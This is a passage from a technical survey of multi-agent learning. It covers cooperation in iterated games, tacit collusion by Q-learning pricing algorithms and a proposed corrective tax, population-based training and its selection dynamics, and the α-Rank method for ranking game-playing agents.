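With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 used earlier, defecting against grim trigger earns 5 once and then 1 per round, while cooperating earns 3 per round, so cooperation is better if $\gamma>\tfrac12$. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a defector earns 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, while a cooperator earns 3 in each of those two rounds. The totals are equal, so any discounting favours defection. If a cooperator instead loses 1 and gives the partner 5, cooperation is better when $\gamma$ exceeds 1/5 against grim trigger and 1/4 against win-stay, lose-shift.

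Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is missing from the list. Geng and colleagues explain that a player facing tit-for-tat does better by always cooperating if the future matters enough, and by always defecting otherwise. Tit-for-tat can still be a stage on the way to cooperation. When their agents learned to choose among whole strategies, the population went from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to a more forgiving version, and finally to a cycle of strategies during which nearly everyone cooperated.

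*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) gives a condition under which a population restricted to strategies between always defecting and tit-for-tat converges to tit-for-tat. Without that restriction, the paper proves only convergence to defection.

Exploration disrupts the grim-trigger equilibrium far more than the other cooperative equilibrium, win-stay, lose-shift. Suppose each agent takes the action it considers worse in 5 per cent of rounds. Two grim-trigger agents stop cooperating after a single mistake and resume only when both make a mistake in the same round, so both cooperate in 2.5 per cent of rounds. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, so both cooperate in about 82 per cent of rounds.

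### Which equilibrium learners reach

When several outcomes are stable, the deterministic equations predict that learners stay in the basin where they started, but real learners can leave it. Geng and colleagues started pairs of Q-learners at always defect, with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5, a discount factor of 0.999 and batches of 64 rounds. On average over 100 runs, the agents moved to win-stay, lose-shift, because random variation between batches pushed them out of the defecting equilibrium. In a stag hunt, the escape rate fell exponentially with batch size. Large batches keep learners close to the deterministic equations, and can therefore also trap them in a worse outcome.

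With constant exploration, learners may keep moving between equilibria, so Meylahn and Schäfer ask how much time they spend in each. They compare how easily noise can reverse the agents' preferences. At each equilibrium, they find the state where the values of the two actions are closest and treat the equilibrium with the larger difference as more stable. With a cost $c$ and a benefit $b$, an agent that always defects would lose $c$ by cooperating once. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defection gains $c$ now and loses $b-c$ in the next round. When exploration is rare, cooperation is therefore the more stable outcome if

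$$\gamma(b-c)-c>c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma>\frac{2c}{b-c}.$$

This threshold is twice the discount factor needed for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.5, and it rises to about 0.63 when agents choose at random in 10 per cent of rounds.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested their rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. It predicted whether cooperation or defection would dominate with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and a constant guess scores at most 0.5. The rule is a heuristic, and the simulations excluded discount factors above 0.85 because the learners then switched too slowly to measure reliably.

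*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without noise. When agents change their policies gradually, the differences in value between competing best responses determine key parts of the basins of attraction.

A high discount factor also helps cooperation in replicator models of whole populations. In one such model, where strategies are sequences of actions, *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) proves that the basin of defection shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1 and the sequences grow longer.

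### Pricing algorithms

Firms that let software set their prices play a similar game, in which cooperation means collusion against buyers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated Q-learning programs that chose among 15 prices and remembered the prices from the last round. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 100 per cent is monopoly profit, two programs reached about 85 per cent on average, three reached 64 per cent and four reached 56 per cent. The programs did not communicate. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and all then gradually returned to high prices.

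Norman looked for a tax that would prevent collusion, and modeled the firms as Cross learners because the replicator equation describes them. Each firm chooses a whole pricing rule, such as grim trigger, and earns that rule's long-run average profit before it updates. Norman proved that if each firm starts with some chance of choosing every rule and takes small enough steps, any point where learning comes to rest is an equilibrium of this game, possibly a collusive one.

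The tax charges each firm for the harm its rule currently does to the other firm and to consumers, so both firms learn as if they were trying to maximise total welfare. If welfare is a concave function of the firms' policies, the replicator equation converges to the best outcome whenever every rule starts with positive probability. Under the same condition, Cross learners with small steps come close to that outcome with high probability. The regulator must observe the probabilities with which firms choose their rules, and Norman suggests that a platform could require firms to submit them. The regulator does not need to know each firm's private costs or the best outcome in advance.

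Norman illustrated the theory with a prisoner's dilemma in which two firms each receive 0.4 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. The firms chose among the 16 rules with one-round memory in 100 runs of 50,000 updates each. With a step size of 0.01 and no tax, they almost always settled on grim trigger. With the tax, they mostly settled on always defecting, and the probability of both choosing grim trigger fell to 0.012.

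This example's welfare function contains products of the two firms' probabilities and is not concave, so the theorem does not guarantee the result. The tax also takes a firm's whole profit plus the loss to society, which leaves the firm with nothing at best, though a regulator could refund a fixed amount without changing the replicator equation.

The proofs do not apply to the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which learn a price for each state instead of choosing among the $15^{225}$ possible complete rules. If Q-learners keep exploring, the entropy term also moves their rest points away from Nash equilibria, as Norman acknowledges. The closest proof for Q-learning is in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), which gives conditions under which learners move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. The proof assumes that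 a single learner plays against itself, whereas competing firms would each have their own learner.

### Is the collusion real?

Economists disagree about whether such programs have learned to collude or have only stopped learning too early. Meylahn and Schäfer report that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute the high prices largely to the programs exploring less over time. On this view, the apparent punishments may be a by-product of learning rather than a strategy that keeps prices high.

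Geng and colleagues show that incomplete learning can produce cooperation even in a one-round donation game, where defection is always better. Two Q-learners with the same optimistic starting values can end up cooperating most of the time if they explore too little. When both switch to defection, its estimated value falls quickly, while the value of cooperation is rarely updated and stays high, so they return to cooperating. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this cooperation disappears once they choose at random in more than about 29 per cent of rounds.

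In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, by contrast, cooperation dominated in many settings where exploration never faded. In those settings, win-stay, lose-shift made cooperation worthwhile for each agent. However, the game had two actions, so the results do not settle what happens when firms choose among many prices.

An investigator can test a pair of programs by freezing one and training a new program against it until the new one finds a best response. If the new program earns clearly more by undercutting, the high prices depend on the original rival's failure to learn. If the new program also learns to keep prices high, the frozen program's strategy makes collusion profitable, and more training alone is unlikely to end the collusion.

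## Population-based training

The imitators described earlier copied single actions. In population-based training, an agent copies another agent's whole neural network and its hyperparameters, the settings that control how the network learns. These include the learning rate and the strength of any bonus for random behaviour. Gradient descent does not adjust hyperparameters, so engineers usually find good values through many separate training runs. Population-based training searches for them during a single run.

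### The algorithm

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 networks in parallel, each with its own random initial weights and settings. Every network repeats four steps:

1. It learns by gradient descent for a while, typically 1 to 10 million steps in the game-playing experiments.
2. It measures its performance. The measure can differ from the one that gradient descent improves, and does not need to have a gradient.
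3. If it ranks in the bottom 20 per cent, it replaces its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20 per cent. Breeders and biologists call this truncation selection.
4. If it has copied another network, it multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and resumes learning.

The settings can change at every cycle, so the method finds a schedule rather than a single good value. The table compares the best networks it produces with baselines. In the three game-playing tasks, the baseline is random search, which trains the same number of networks without copying. In the other two tasks, it is a carefully tuned learning schedule.

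| Task | Networks | Baseline | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DeepMind Lab levels (human = 100) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| 4 Atari games (human = 100) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| 6 StarCraft II mini-games (human = 100) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The gains depend on copying both weights and settings. On four DeepMind Lab levels with 20 networks, random search scored 58 on average, copying only weights 55, copying only settings 43, and copying both 68. One likely reason is that settings suited to a strong network late in training may not suit a weak one.

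### Capture the flag

In those experiments, a game-playing network's score did not depend on the rest of the population. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018; the study appeared in *Science* in 2019) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. The agents played two against two on randomly generated maps, and each agent's score depended on the others because teammates and opponents came from the same population.

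An agent's fitness was its chance of winning, estimated from Elo ratings like those used in chess. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, so two copies of an agent have a 64 per cent chance of beating two copies of an agent rated 50 points lower.

Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing, because one result after five minutes says little about thousands of actions. Each agent therefore also had 13 internal reward weights $w$ for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Gradient learning adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to collect these rewards, while selection adjusted the weights $w$ and the other settings $h$ to win matches:

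$$\text{learning: } \max_\theta\, E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\Big], \qquad \text{selection: } \max_{w,\,h}\, P(\text{win}),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the game event at time $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled.

A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players on maps that neither side had seen. Two professional game testers learned to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map after six hours, by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. On changing maps, the testers won only 25 per cent of games after twelve hours of practice. The agents reacted faster than people and hit 80 per cent of their tags, compared with 48 per cent for people, but they still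 won more often than people when Jaderberg and colleagues reduced their accuracy to the human level.

When a population plays only against itself, its average win rate is always one half if draws count as half a win. Win rates can therefore rank the agents but cannot show whether the population is improving. Measuring improvement requires outside opponents, such as the scripted bots and human players in this study.

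### Selection by rank

Suppose for now that the networks do not learn between comparisons and that copies are exact. Let $x_i$ be the share of type $i$ in the population, $t_i$ its share of the top fifth and $b_i$ its share of the bottom fifth. When the bottom fifth copies the top fifth, the expected change is

$$E[\Delta x_i] = \tfrac15\,(t_i - b_i).$$

Scores affect the change in each type's share only through their ranking. The table gives these changes for different scores in a population of ten networks, two of type A, six of type B and two of type C.

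| Scores of A, B, C | Truncation, one round | Replicator equation, rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | +0.2, 0, −0.2 | +0.2, 0, −0.2 |
| 12, 2, 1 | +0.2, 0, −0.2 | +1.64, −1.08, −0.56 |
| 2.01, 2, 1.99 | +0.2, 0, −0.2 | +0.002, 0, −0.002 |

Truncation and the replicator equation agree in the first row only because of the numbers chosen. In the second row, A's high score raises the average above B's score, so B declines under the replicator equation but keeps its share under truncation. Proportional imitation would give the results in the replicator column.

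With two types, the share $x$ of the better type grows in each round by the smallest of $x$, $\tfrac15$ and $1-x$. In a large population, this share rises from 1 to 100 per cent in nine rounds, however small the better type's advantage. Under the replicator equation, the share would rise more slowly the smaller the advantage, and would never quite reach 100 per cent.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tried binary tournament, a rule in which each network is compared with another chosen at random and copies it if the other has a higher score. The size of the difference again has no effect. Traulsen and Hauert call the corresponding population dynamics "imitate the better" and distinguish them from the replicator equation.

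Selection that ignores the size of payoff differences can prevent a population from settling on a mixture. In the earlier one-population game where agents earn 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, the replicator equation leads to equal shares. Under truncation, the rarer type always ranks higher and gains a fifth of the population, so a type that starts at 40 per cent alternates between 40 and 60 per cent indefinitely. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, studied simple games with stable mixed equilibria and found that truncation, ranking and tournament selection never reached them. Boltzmann selection, which weights types by an exponential of their payoff, reached them only when selection was weak enough.

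Noise can bring the replicator equation back. Suppose each measured score is the type's true score $f_i$ plus normal noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every type, and that $\sigma$ is large compared with the differences between types. A slightly better type then has a slightly higher chance of reaching the top fifth and a slightly lower chance of falling into the bottom fifth. To first order,

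$$E[\Delta x_i] \approx \frac{0.56}{\sigma}\,x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

The replicator equation therefore describes truncation selection best when a single comparison gives the least information. *Truncation selection and payoff distributions applied to the replicator equation* (2016) proves a related result for a rule that removes everyone whose payoff is below a fixed threshold. That rule reduces to the replicator equation if payoffs have the same variance in every pairing of strategies. If the variances differ, a suitable threshold can make any rest point on the boundary stable or unstable.

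Truncation can also favour the type with the lower average score when its scores are noisier. Suppose half the networks always score 2, while the other half usually score 3 but score −10 in a fifth of evaluations, for an average of 0.4. The unreliable networks fill the whole top fifth but only half of the bottom fifth, so their share rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

Symmetric risks have no such effect. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* (Kolodny and Stern, 2017) compared a safe strategy that pays 10 with a risky one that pays 5 or 15 with equal probability. When offspring were proportional to payoff, the safe strategy took over in 53 to 56 per cent of runs. If only the top fifth of an evenly split population reproduced, every parent would be a risk-taker. In population-based training, the bottom fifth, which is replaced, would also be all risk-takers,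 so the gains and losses would cancel.

### Learning within agents, selection between them

Real networks do learn between comparisons, so two processes change the population at different speeds. If $L$ is the average improvement from one period of gradient learning, and $F_{\text{top}}$ and $F_{\text{bottom}}$ are the average scores of the top and bottom fifths afterwards, the population's average score changes over a full cycle by

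$$\Delta \bar f = L + \tfrac15\,(F_{\text{top}} - F_{\text{bottom}}).$$

If the top fifth of networks averages a score of 120 and the bottom fifth 60, replacing the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth immediately raises the population's average by 12, because the copies inherit everything the better networks have learned. In the usual biological model, offspring inherit their parents' genes but not their skills. Jaderberg and colleagues compare their method to "Lamarckian" evolutionary algorithms, named after the early theory that organisms pass on acquired traits.

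Changing a setting such as the learning rate affects performance only through what the network learns afterward. A poor setting can therefore spread if it is paired with good weights that earlier settings produced.

Because networks inherit weights as well as settings, a replicator equation that tracks only the shares of settings cannot describe the method. Two networks with identical settings but different weights have different scores and prospects, so settings alone do not determine fitness. They would if every network restarted training from scratch after each comparison, but the method would then lose much of its benefit.

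The formal evolutionary analysis therefore covers parts of the method. Ficici and colleagues analysed truncation among fixed strategies. In *Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices*, Morsky and Bauch (2017) simulated players on a grid. When the cut-off depended on the population, mild truncation increased cooperation in the stag hunt and severe truncation reduced it. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) calculates which mixtures of strategies survive a fixed payoff threshold. Unlike selection by rank, such a threshold can eliminate the entire population. None of these analyses includes networks that learn between rounds of selection.

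Words such as "fitness", "mutation" and "lineage" describe what the complete algorithm does, but no theorem about the replicator equation follows from them. On Garrido-Merchán's scale of correspondences between models, this is a structural analogy, meaning that the two share a form but results transfer only under assumptions that generally fail. Hennes and colleagues mention population-based training in the same sentence as the formal links between learning and evolution, but their derivation concerns learning inside one agent.

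### Favouring short-term gains

Selection favors changes that improve performance by the next comparison. Lowering the learning rate often improves performance immediately, because smaller updates let the network refine its current solution. Networks that keep a high rate might find a better solution later, but they are replaced before then because they rank lower in the comparison.

In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) compared learning-rate schedules on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. Networks trained on schedules from ordinary population-based training reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-tuned schedule that kept the learning rate high for longer.

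Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group selects networks by current performance. The others select networks whose weights improve fastest when extra "evaluator" networks copy them and continue training with the next group's settings. This assumes that of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. The resulting schedules reached 76.5 per cent with 50 networks and 76.0 per cent with 22.

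Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, consider that assumption too strong and let some networks train for longer before comparing them. Their method, MF-PBT, splits 32 agents into four groups, which select every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Strong agents can migrate between groups. A fast group that is behind a slower one copies both its weights and its settings, but a slow group takes only the weights from a faster one, so that greedy settings do not spread to it. The table shows the mean score of the middle half of seven runs on two simulated walking tasks.

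| Task and training steps | Random search | Ordinary PBT | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 50 million | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 |
| Humanoid, 1 billion | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Walker2D, 50 million | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 |
| Walker2D, 1 billion | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, ordinary population-based training outperformed random search at first but barely improved over the next 950 million steps. After a billion steps, it performed worse than random search on four of the five tasks tested and about the same on the fifth. A variant called PB2, which chooses new settings by Bayesian optimisation instead of random perturbation, also fell behind in the long run, so better guesses about settings do not solve the problem.

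Selecting less often helps, but the best interval depends on the task. Among the single-interval versions, an interval of 50 million steps worked best on Humanoid and 25 million on another task, HalfCheetah. MF-PBT matched or beat the final score of every single-interval version, so the user does not need to choose one. Doulazmi and colleagues did not compare it with FIRE PBT, which has no public implementation.

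### Losing diversity

A lost lineage never returns, just like a lost action in a finite group of imitators. In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew, all the final networks descended from a single initial one. This would happen even if scores were pure noise. If there are 32 agents and a quarter of them copy another quarter in each round, a standard calculation from population genetics shows that it takes about 85 rounds for all agents to share one ancestor. A run of a billion steps with selection every million steps has 1,000 rounds, and real differences in score make lineages disappear faster.

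Population-based training works less well with small populations. With 10 networks, it did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games, including Amidar, where it scored 1,511 against 1,742. With 80 networks, it did better than random search on all four games, scoring 3,018 against 2,055 on Amidar. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 networks were enough for consistent gains.

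Doulazmi and colleagues separated the effect of lost diversity from that of greedy settings by giving all 32 agents the same fixed settings and letting them copy only weights. Ordinary population-based training still did worse than 32 independent agents on some tasks, which bad settings could not explain. MF-PBT improved performance substantially even with fixed settings. Part of the benefit of these methods therefore comes from copying the weights of agents that happened to explore well, so a fair test of any tuning method should include a version that copies weights but keeps the settings fixed.

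### Noisy comparisons

Copying an agent that got lucky during training can help, because its weights preserve what it found, but luck during evaluation does nothing for the copy. Suppose two agents' true average scores differ by half the standard deviation of a single episode's score. Ranking them by their averages over 10 episodes puts the worse one first about 13 per cent of the time. Doulazmi and colleagues used 512 episodes per evaluation. With that many, such an error would be practically impossible, and agents whose difference was a fifth as large would be misranked only about 5 per cent of the time.

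When long evaluations take too much computing time, the algorithm can require stronger evidence before one network copies another. In some experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues compared each network's last 10 episodes with those of one random rival, and the network copied the rival only if the rival passed a statistical test. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, such a test would reduce wrong copies in the example above from 13 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but it would also reduce correct copies from 87 to about 30 per cent, so good networks would spread more slowly.

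## Ranking agents with α-Rank

Population-based training copies the agents with the best scores, which assumes that the agents can be put in order. Tournament results do not always give an order, because one agent may usually beat a second, which usually beats a third, which usually beats the first. Omidshafiei and colleagues designed α-Rank for such cases. It models a population whose members copy one another's choice of agent, and scores each agent by the share of time the population spends using it.

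### From match results to scores

α-Rank treats whole trained agents as the actions of a larger game, called a meta-game. For a tournament between $n$ agents, it takes five steps:

1. Play every pair of agents against each other many times, and record each agent's average payoff in a table.
2. Imagine $m$ individuals who all use agent $i$, and let one of them switch to agent $j$. The individuals then copy one another by the Fermi rule, with intensity of selection $\alpha$, until they all use the same agent. The fixation probability $\rho_{ij}$ is the chance that they all end up using $j$.
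3. Assume that such switches, or mutations, are so rare that the population always settles on one agent before the next occurs. The agent in use then describes the whole population. Each of the other $n-1$ agents is equally likely to be the next mutant, so a mutation moves the population from $i$ to $j$ with probability $\rho_{ij}/(n-1)$. This defines a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one.
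4. Find the chain's stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time in each state. These shares are the scores.
5. Repeat with larger values of $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing.

The fixation probability has a simple formula. Let $\Delta$ be agent $j$'s payoff against $i$ minus $i$'s payoff against $j$. Whenever the number of mutants changes, a fall is $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$ times as likely as a rise, however many mutants there are. This is the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory, and its solution is

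$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if $\Delta=0$.

When players have different roles, each role has its own population, and a state is a profile listing the agent each population uses. Only one population changes its agent at a time, and $\Delta$ is the resulting change in its player's payoff. OpenSpiel's *Alpha-Rank*, which documents a public implementation, uses rock-paper-scissors as an example.

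### A cycle and a weaker agent

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors pays 1 and a loss −1, and let $m=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$. A mutant that beats the agent in use has $\Delta=2$, so it takes over with probability

$$\frac{1-e^{-0.2}}{1-e^{-10}}\approx 0.18 .$$

A mutant with no advantage would take over with probability 0.02, and a losing mutant would do so with probability 0.00001. The population therefore moves from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock, at the same rate each time. Each agent gets a score of one third.

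If we add a fourth agent that always loses to rock and wins 40 per cent of its games against paper and scissors, the scores at $\alpha=0.1$ are 33.6 per cent for rock, 32.8 for paper, 32.1 for scissors and 1.5 for the new agent. At $\alpha=1$ the new agent's score is practically zero, and the other three are back at one third each.

Elo ratings, by contrast, assign one number to each agent and predict the result of a match from the difference between two numbers. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings put rock 75 points above paper and scissors, and the newcomer 152 points below them. Rock leads only because of its results against the newcomer, the weakest agent. The ratings also imply that rock should beat paper 61 per cent of the time, although it always loses. With ten copies of the newcomer in the tournament, rock's lead over paper grows to 338 points. Omidshafiei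 and colleagues' reasons for replacing Elo include its inability to represent cycles and the inflation of ratings by copies of weak agents.

Copies of a weak agent do not change α-Rank scores once $\alpha$ is large, but copies of an agent in the cycle do. If a second rock joins the original three agents, paper's score rises to 40 per cent, while scissors and the two rocks get 20 per cent each. The population now leaves scissors twice as fast, because two of the three possible mutants beat it. A developer could therefore raise an agent's rank by entering extra copies of an opponent it beats. Anyone using α-Rank for a public leaderboard should remove near-duplicates first.

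### Why not use a Nash equilibrium?

One could instead compute a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game and rank agents by their probabilities in it. Omidshafiei and colleagues give three objections. Finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in general games. A game can have many equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them. And learning dynamics often fail to reach any of them, so an equilibrium may be a poor guide to how the agents would fare in long-run competition.

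Their alternative starts from the preference graph, which has an arrow from one profile to another when a single player benefits from making that switch. A sink component is a set of profiles that can all be reached from one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. A strict Nash equilibrium is a sink component with a single profile. In matching pennies, the only sink component is the cycle through all four profiles.

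A Markov-Conley chain is a random walk on a sink component that takes each improvement with equal probability. It can also switch between strategies with equal payoffs, but with a smaller probability. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the probability that a harmful mutant takes over goes to zero, and α-Rank's Markov chain becomes this random walk. The walk can't leave a sink component once it enters, so when there are several, α-Rank uses a large finite $\alpha$ or adds a little noise to connect the components and obtain a single ranking.

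The chain is named after Charles Conley, who proved that every dynamical system splits into recurrent parts and transient points that flow towards them. A point is recurrent if arbitrarily small jumps, like those used earlier for noisy learners, can bring the system back to it. Omidshafiei and colleagues state that the replicator equation has finitely many stable recurrent parts that no path leaves, and that each contains at least one Markov-Conley chain.

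The random walk does not depend on the size of payoff differences. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors by 1, paper beats rock by 0.5 and scissors beat paper by 0.1. The Nash equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. α-Rank gives each strategy 1/3, because exactly one of the others can displace it. Under the replicator equation, the average policy over time approaches the Nash probabilities. The "share of time" in α-Rank therefore refers to a hypothetical population and shouldn't be read as a forecast for learners.

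### Do sink components match the outcomes of learning?

*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved the conjecture that each sink component corresponds to exactly one attractor of the replicator equation. Such a correspondence would have made the link to the replicator equation much stronger. The paper also disproved a stronger form of the conjecture, that the attractor consists of all the policies whose possible profiles lie in the component.

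Their three-player counterexample contains a small game that shows what goes wrong. Each player has two actions. All three earn 1 if an odd number of them choose the second action, and 0 otherwise. Start from the profile where nobody chooses it. Any one player gains by switching, but after that no one else does, so no sequence of single improvements leads to the profile where all three choose the second action. Learners who adjust together can get there. If all three choose it with the same probability $w$, the replicator equation becomes

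$$\dot w = w(1-w)(2w-1)^2 ,$$

which is never negative. From near zero, $w$ rises to one half, and from just above one half it rises to one. The full game places the two end profiles in different sink components, yet any attractor that contains the first must also contain the second. For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou join several such paths end to end and again obtain two sink components with only one attractor.

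Every attractor still contains at least one sink component, so a game has finitely many attractors. Biggar and Papadimitriou credit this result to 2023 work by Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames. They also give a condition under which the stronger conjecture holds in two-player games. The condition applies to each two-by-two part of the game that has exactly three of its four profiles in the sink component. At the corner opposite the missing profile, the players' gains from leaving must not outweigh their losses. A computer can check this quickly. All two-player zero-sum games meet the condition, as do potential games, so the counterexamples matter mainly for general-sum games and for games with more players.

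Even where the match is exact, a sink component can include behaviour that learners abandon. For example, matching pennies can be extended with a third action for the second player that always pays that player half a point less than tails and the first player half a point more. The action is strictly dominated, so it dies out under the replicator equation from any start that uses all actions. But it pays more than heads when the first player shows heads, so an arrow leads to it and it belongs to the sink component. With $\alpha$ large, α-Rank gives the profiles that contain it a combined score of about 11 per cent. Removing dominated agents before computing the ranking is therefore worthwhile.

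### Rankings of game-playing agents

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to agents for board games, simulated soccer and poker.

| Meta-game | Candidates | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 7 versions | 1.00 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 56 snapshots from one training run | 0.39, 0.22, 0.19, 0.14 |
| Soccer, two against two | 10 agents | 0.42, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14 |
| Kuhn poker, three players | 64 profiles | 0.22, 0.14, 0.12 |
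| Kuhn poker, four players | 256 profiles | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 |
| Leduc poker | 9 profiles | 1.00 |

The AlphaGo result is the simplest, with no cycles. The full program, which combines two neural networks with simulated games, receives the whole score. The other six versions differ in strength but all score zero because α-Rank does not distinguish between agents that the population eventually leaves for good.

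In chess, α-Rank placed the final AlphaZero snapshot first, but the ranking did not strictly follow training time. A snapshot from 86 per cent through training ranked fifth, ahead of those from 89, 90 and 93 per cent. Omidshafiei and colleagues compared the α-Rank scores with the most random Nash equilibrium, which is unique in a two-player zero-sum game. Both methods generally favoured recent snapshots, though older ones sometimes regained a positive score later in training.

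The soccer tournament contained many cycles, and six of the ten agents had a positive α-Rank score. The original soccer study had singled out only the top three.

In poker, α-Rank ranks combinations of strategies, one for each player. The Kuhn poker strategies came from successive rounds of fictitious play, and the combination in which every player used the strategy from the latest round ranked second with three players and fifth with four. In Leduc poker, the combination of the two earliest policies received the entire score. These rankings show which combinations survive competition among the strategies in the payoff table, but not how well a strategy would do against an opponent outside it.

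### Choosing α

The uneven version of rock-paper-scissors shows how a sweep over $\alpha$ can mislead. With 50 individuals, the scores are:

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| 1 | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If the sweep stopped at $\alpha = 1$, paper would look like the clear winner, and the ranking would seem stable because it barely changes between 0.1 and 1. Paper leads there because scissors beat it so narrowly that a scissors mutant often fails to take over. With a larger $\alpha$, even this narrow advantage lets the mutant take over reliably. The sweep should continue until the smallest payoff difference in the table, multiplied by $\alpha$, is well above 1. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), which ranks policies in games with changing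 states, also found that the ranking had not settled at smaller values of $\alpha$.

When a game has several sink components, the two ways of connecting them can also give different rankings. In the stag hunt with one population per player, the score of mutual hare hunting is $e^{(m-1)\alpha}$ times that of mutual stag hunting. With $m=50$ individuals and $\alpha=0.1$, this ratio is about 134, so a large finite $\alpha$ gives hare hunting practically the whole score. If $\alpha$ is instead infinite and every harmful switch has the same small probability, each outcome gets half the score. An analyst should therefore report which version produced a ranking and treat the relative scores of separate sink components with caution.

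### Noisy tables

When $\alpha$ is large, the ranking depends on the sign of each payoff difference, and a sign estimated from a finite number of games may be wrong. In the uneven game, scissors beat paper by 0.1, which corresponds to winning 55 per cent of games. After 100 games, paper has about a 13 per cent chance of being ahead. Paper would then appear to beat both rivals, and its score would rise from one third to one.

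Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many games are enough. Suppose payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, and any two of a player's strategies differ by at least $d$ against the same opponents. For infinite $\alpha$, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least $1-\delta$ if each of the $|S|$ profiles gets more than

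$$\frac{8M^2}{d^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|K}{\delta}$$

games, where $K$ is the number of players. For ten agents in a two-player game with payoffs between −1 and 1, a 95 per cent guarantee takes about 7,200 games per profile if $d$ is 0.1 and about 180,000 if it is 0.02. Their bound for finite $\alpha$ grows exponentially with $\alpha$ and the population size. At $\alpha=1$ with 50 individuals it exceeds $10^{80}$ games, so it has no use as a guide to sample size.

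Since nobody knows $d$ in advance, Rowland and colleagues also propose an adaptive procedure. It keeps a confidence interval for each payoff and plays more games only for comparisons whose intervals still overlap. The procedure cannot finish if two payoffs are exactly equal. In *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021) choose the match expected to give the most information about the final ranking. This can save many games, because the order of two agents that both score zero does not affect the result.

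### The size of the table

A tournament between interchangeable players has one state per agent, so the 56 chess snapshots need only 56 states. With $K$ separate roles and $k$ agents for each, there are $k^K$ profiles. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the method tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of profiles. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *αᵅ-Rank*, object that the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players, and they conjecture that finding the top profile from a plain list of strategies is NP-hard. They report that the original team, when asked, said the method's input was the full payoff table. Both descriptions of the running time are correct, but the exponential growth is what matters to someone who still has to fill in the table.

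Yang and colleagues also estimate that building the transition matrix for 20 players with 8 strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars. This figure looks wrong, because their own operation count and quoted computing price give roughly $70,000. The matrix would still be impractical, because its nonzero entries would fill several hundred exabytes.

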